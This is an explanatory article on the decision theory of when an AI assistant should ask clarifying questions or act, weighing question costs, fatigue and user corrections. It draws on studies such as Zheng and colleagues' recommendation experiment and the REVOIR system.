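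Time is the easiest part to convert into points. Zheng and colleagues paid people £3 for an online study with a median length of 17 minutes, which is about 18 pence a minute. Suppose the person looking for a flat would pay £1 a month more for each extra point of value. Over a twelve-month lease, a point is then worth £12, and ten minutes of reading about the station flat cost

(10 × £0.18) / £12 = 0.15 points.

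At this rate, 2 points correspond to more than two hours, which is a more plausible cost for a viewing across town than for a message. She may value her evening at several times what people accept for an online study, but even at five times the rate, the ten minutes cost only 0.75 points. The cost in points depends heavily on how much money a point is worth. If she is buying cheap earphones and a point is worth 10 pence, the ten minutes cost 18 points at the original rate. An assistant that handles both tasks therefore can't use one fixed cost in points.

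Delay can matter more than reading time. Suppose she replies after a day, and there is a 5% chance that someone else takes the canal flat in the meantime, leaving her with a flat worth 40 points. The expected loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, ten times the cost of reading.

Irritation is harder to estimate, and it differs between people. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, score AI assistants partly on whether they ask clarifying questions, but acknowledge that an experienced user may know her request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions.

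A system can allow for such differences by letting users set the cost themselves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users state how many words they are willing to read and write per message. A message within the budget costs nothing. The cost of a longer message rises in proportion to the extra words and reaches 1, the highest possible reward, at twice the budget. With a reading budget of 100 words, a 130-word question costs 0.3. This is easy to set up, but every question within the budget is free, no matter how many the user has already been asked.

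### How questions change what people do next

In their online study, Zheng and colleagues tested how clarifying questions affect people's use of the recommendation that follows. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or planning a night in New York. Half the participants received a recommendation straight away. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options and a short description of each option's benefit and drawback.

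Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. In one, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, and the participant could choose to install it herself or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about two of the three parts and followed the answers. But two of each participant's three recommendations broke one fixed requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the mistake by checking the recommendation against the requirements on the screen.

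| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Few participants found the questions a burden. The average agreement that answering took extra effort was 2.8 out of 7, and the average usefulness rating was nearly 8 out of 10. With the questions, participants asked for changes based on personal preference after 11% of recommendations instead of 19%, so the questions probably saved some later work. The researchers did not report how long people took to answer, so it isn't clear whether answering took less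 time than the 46 seconds saved afterwards.

Participants saved some of that time by checking less, which is a drawback even though it looks like a benefit when only time is measured. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people consider a topic settled once they have answered a question about it.

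Participants kept the flawed part of a recommendation 66% of the time after questions and 57% of the time without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the difference is real, one recommendation in ten breaks a requirement, and each missed mistake loses 30 points. Reduced checking then loses an average of 0.1 × 0.09 × 30 = 0.27 points per recommendation. If two recommendations in three were flawed, as in the experiment, the average loss would be 1.8 points. An assistant can reduce this loss by checking its own recommendations against the requirements, especially the parts it has asked about.

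The experiment doesn't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better fit. When the assistant asked no questions, it chose between the preference options at random, so those participants had more reason to want changes. Participants also didn't have to live with the result, and people choosing a real home would probably check more carefully.

### Fatigue

UCLA Anderson Review's *Search Fatigue* describes a study by Raluca Ursu, Qianyun Zhang and Elisabeth Honka, who followed more than 4,600 Dutch shoppers for ten weeks as they looked for clothes and shoes online. Over 40% of those who visited popular fashion sites took a break and came back about a week later, on average. In the researchers' model, the fatigue from visiting one more site had ten times the effect of the time and psychological burden of the visit itself.

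If the same ratio held for questions about flats, ten minutes of reading would cost about 1.6 points instead of 0.15. That is a big assumption, because visiting a shop's website is not the same as answering an assistant's questions. But the estimate suggests that an assistant that counts only minutes may badly underestimate the cost of a long series of questions.

Suppose each candidate's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first three questions cost 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The stopping threshold for a question of cost c is 1 − √(2c), which gives 0.717, 0.6 and 0.51. If the first candidate is worth 0.65, the assistant should stop, because that is above the second question's threshold of 0.6. If the second question also cost 0.04, the assistant should ask it.

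With exact answers and required inspection, the one-step rule remains optimal. The best value known so far never falls and the thresholds never rise, so once no question is worth asking, none will be later. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on optimal stopping theory, proves more generally that stopping is optimal if the one-step rule calls for it now and would keep calling for it whatever happened next.

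The argument fails if costs can fall from one question to the next. With the three costs reversed, the questions cost 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. If the fallback is worth 0.55, the first question gains 0.101, less than its cost, so the one-step rule stops. Looking two questions ahead doesn't help, because the best plan with at most two questions still loses about 0.007. But a plan that allows all three gains about 0.017 after costs, because the low cost of the third question makes the first worth asking.

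Later questions take less effort when the first includes work the person does only once, such as learning where the districts of a new city are. *Pandora's Problem with Combinatorial Cost* (Berger, Ezra and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two boxes, each holding 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing. Opening either box costs 1, and the other is then free. Neither box is worth opening on its own at that cost, so the index rule opens neither. Opening both finds at least one prize with probability 5/9 and earns 2 × 5/9 − 1 = 1/9 on average.

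Rest can also lower the cost of a question. *Search Gaps and Consumer Fatigue*, the published version of the shopping study, extends Weitzman's model to searchers who pause and resume. *Search Fatigue, Choice Deferral, and Closure* (Ning, Villas-Boas and Yao, 2025) studies people who have to put off a decision because something interrupts their search before they are ready. An assistant can therefore wait and ask later instead of asking now or stopping. Suppose the best known value is 0.55, and the next question has an expected gain of 0.101 and costs 0.12 tonight but 0.04 tomorrow. The question isn't worth asking tonight, but it is worth waiting to ask tomorrow if the delay costs less than 0.061.

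### Why the order changes too

Fatigue makes a question's cost depend on its place in the sequence, which changes the best order for unlike candidates even when the one-step rule would stop at the right time. At a cost of 2, the houseboat has a reservation value of 90 and the station flat 85, so the index rule starts with the houseboat. With fatigue, the first question might instead cost 2 and the second 4, whichever flats they concern, with the canal flat available at 70.

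If the assistant asks about the houseboat first, the answer is disappointing nine times out of ten, and the assistant then loses 4 points by asking about the station flat. The average result is 75.6, compared with 76 if it asks about the station flat first. If the answer about the station flat is disappointing, the expected gain from asking about the houseboat only equals the 4 points deducted for asking, so the assistant can stop.

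The first question costs the person 2 in either order, so the better order depends on the cost of the second. At a cost of 4, the reservation values are 80 for the station flat and 70 for the houseboat, and ranking by them gives the right order here. In a longer list, each position has its own cost, so a single reservation value per flat can't be right for every position. With only a few flats, the assistant can compare the possible sequences directly.

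Berger and colleagues prove that a fixed order can still be optimal if each box never becomes more expensive to open as the searcher opens others. Fatigue makes later boxes more expensive, so their result doesn't cover it. Even when the result applies, the best order can be very hard to find. For more general costs, the best order may depend on what the searcher finds. In one of their examples, either of two boxes is free to open alone, but opening both costs 20. The searcher does best by opening a third box first and using what's inside to decide which of the two to open.

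Earlier payments can also change the stopping point. In *Sequential Search with Planning*, Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) consider a firm that explores three sites in a fixed order. Each site is worth 100 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, and inspecting one costs 10. The firm also has to pay for access, either in advance or as it goes. After two sites, a firm that has already paid for access to the third should continue if its best find is worth less than 80. A firm that would have to pay another 10 for access should continue only if its best find is worth less than 60. If the best find is worth 70, only the firm that has already paid should continue.

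The same applies to someone who has already taken an afternoon off for viewings. She has given up the afternoon whether or not she sees another flat, so the assistant should count only the additional cost of seeing it. That is no reason to book her time far in advance. In the example of Sonal and colleagues, paying for one site at a time earns 52.5 on average, while paying for all three at the start earns 25.

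### Asking now or being corrected later

A person can also give the assistant information by rejecting what it has done. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduced REVOIR, an assistant built on a language model that compares asking a question with acting and possibly being corrected. In their tests with ambiguous factual questions, it works as follows:

1. The model writes five guesses at what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. These scores become the weights of the guesses.
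2. It writes five possible questions. For each question and each guess, it imagines the answer that a user with that intention would give.
3. It updates its guesses after each imagined answer, drafts a new response and scores the draft against the guesses. The average score, minus the cost of the question and answer, is the value of asking.
4. It also drafts a response based on what it knows already and estimates the value of acting now. If the user can correct it, this includes the value of trying again after an imagined correction.
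5. If the best question has a higher value than acting, it asks that question and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

With corrections, the value of acting is

expected score now + P(correction) × (expected score after correction − cost of correction).

REVOIR estimates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the weight of its likeliest guess.

Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that a person wants a short commute and otherwise thinks she wants quiet. The right recommendation scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking her which she wants subtracts 0.1. If the recommendation is final, the expected score is 0.6 for acting now and 0.9 for asking, so the assistant should ask. If she can correct a wrong recommendation and the correction subtracts 0.05, the expected score for acting rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98, so the assistant should act. Acting is now better because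 a correction is needed only when the assistant is wrong, whereas the deduction for asking always applies. More generally, if she catches every mistake and a correction puts it right, acting first is better when the chance of a mistake times the deduction for a correction is less than the deduction for a question.

People don't catch every mistake, though. In this example, acting first is better only if she would notice and correct at least 79% of the mistakes. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who were asked no questions said afterwards that they had noticed the specific mistake in only half of the flawed recommendations. Those mistakes were broken requirements, which may be harder to spot than a flat of the wrong kind, but an assistant that relies on corrections needs evidence that its users make them. The choice must also be reversible, which rules out most leases.

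### Results with simulated users

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant prepares meals in a text-based household. The user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first, and the score is the share of these preferences that the finished meal satisfies. With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An assistant that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

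REVOIR needed no training, and without the examples it still satisfied about 50%. An assistant that always asked got a similar result but used eleven times as many questions. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the others could ask along the way. But the researchers set the penalty for asking a question close to zero, so this test shows that REVOIR avoids useless questions but doesn't show how well it weighs useful ones against a person's effort.

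The advantage was smaller on ambiguous factual questions. With a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and no corrections, REVOIR scored between 0.537 and 0.553 out of 1, depending on the word budget, and asked between 1.9 and 5.6 questions. Answering immediately scored 0.495. A standard method in which the model reasons in words before deciding whether to ask scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions. A variant of REVOIR designed only to reduce uncertainty asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.540.

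When users could correct answers, REVOIR relied on their corrections. At the largest word budget, it went from asking 5.6 questions to asking 2.6 and receiving 1.3 corrections, with a slightly higher score. An assistant that asked until it was sure enough increased its questions from 3.9 to 9.9.

With another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering at once often beat every method that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the model listed the actors from several versions. This works like a shortlist from which the user can pick the answer she wants. But the scoring didn't penalize length, and a person might not want to read through four answers to find the right one.

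Language models played the users in all these tests. As a check, nine people read recorded conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where it rejected the answer. Real people may therefore correct the assistant less often than the simulation suggests. REVOIR's results held up when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of its questions, but the researchers call testing with real users an important next step.

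REVOIR also depends on a language model's judgement of how good each response would be. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, asked 11 models whether pieces of information were worth pursuing for given purposes, with over 10,000 judgements per model. Most correlations between models were between 0.2 and 0.6. Those judgements concerned open-ended interviews with no particular decision to make, so they may exaggerate how much models would disagree when helping someone choose a flat. Still, it is safer to have a model estimate the possible answers and their effects on the choice than to ask it directly whether a question is worthwhile, because people can check those estimates against what happens.

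Like the index rule, REVOIR stops when no single further question is worth its cost. But REVOIR has no guarantee that this is the right time to stop, because it may act without asking and one answer can make another question more useful. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this short-sightedness as a limitation. If its estimates are right, REVOIR may stop too early but never too late, because asking a question that is worth its cost on its own is always better than stopping. Like the one-step rule, it may also ask the wrong question first.

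### A working procedure

An assistant can combine these methods in the following order:

1. **Check whether asking is required.** The assistant may need permission, or may have to rule out a bad outcome. If it doesn't have to ask, it should include every candidate it could choose blind among its options. It should also establish whether the person could undo a mistake.
2. **List the questions and their possible answers.** These can include ratings, comparisons and questions about features. Each needs a current price that covers time, delay and fatigue.
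3. **Work out the updated beliefs after each possible answer.** The assistant should allow for mistakes, for links between candidates and for what the person has just seen.
4. **Compare the gain with the cost.** For each question, the assistant finds the best choice after every answer, averages the results and subtracts the value of its current choice. If corrections are possible, it includes them on both sides. If no question is worth its cost, it checks pairs of questions before stopping.
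5. **Ask or act.** If a question or pair passes, the assistant asks the best one. Otherwise it acts, or waits if the same question will soon be cheap enough.
6. **Recompute after the answer.** Beliefs, costs and the best available choice may all have changed.

The assistant can skip most of this analysis and use the index rule if answers are exact, candidates are independent, question costs are fixed, and it must ask about a candidate before choosing it.

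For example, with the canal flat valued at 70 and a person who is wrong 20% of the time, the question about the station flat gained 2.8 points, enough to justify its cost of 2. If she is tired and the question costs 3, the assistant should book the canal flat without asking, unless the cost will drop back to 2 tomorrow and waiting loses less than 0.8 points.

### Signs of failure and a test with people

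An assistant is probably asking too many questions if the answers rarely change its choice, but it should compare how often they do with how often it predicted they would, because a question about an option that is unlikely to be chosen can be worth asking even if the answer usually changes nothing. With exact answers, a question about the station flat should change the booking 40% of the time and one about the houseboat 10%. If an assistant predicted 25 changes in 100 questions and saw only 5, it is overestimating what it can learn by asking.

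Frequent corrections after the assistant stops asking suggest that it stopped too early or misunderstood the answers. A lack of corrections is weaker evidence, since people overlook mistakes. *Proactive Service Agents* notes a similar problem in that an agent that stays silent doesn't find out whether the person needed help. The assistant could therefore ask one more question in a random 5% of the cases where it would otherwise stop. At a cost of 2 points per question, this adds an average of 0.1 points per decision and shows how often the assistant's rule makes it stop too early.

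A proper test would randomly assign real people with real choices to an assistant that follows the procedure, one that always asks a fixed number of questions, or one that never asks. The fixed number should match the average number the first assistant asks, so that any difference between the first two comes from choosing the right questions and the right moment to stop.

The main outcome to measure should be how good the choice turns out to be, minus the cost of the questions. Satisfaction right after the choice is a poor substitute, because the questions may make people feel better understood. For flats, the researchers could ask people a few months after the move how well the choice turned out. They should also record how long people spend answering, how often they correct the assistant and how many give up.

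Such a test needs a lot of people. An exact answer about the station flat gains 6 points after costs. If results vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an advantage of that size over never asking would take about 180 people per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting a 2-point advantage over a fixed number of questions would take about 1,600 per group. Researchers could start with smaller purchases, where each person makes several choices and the results arrive sooner.
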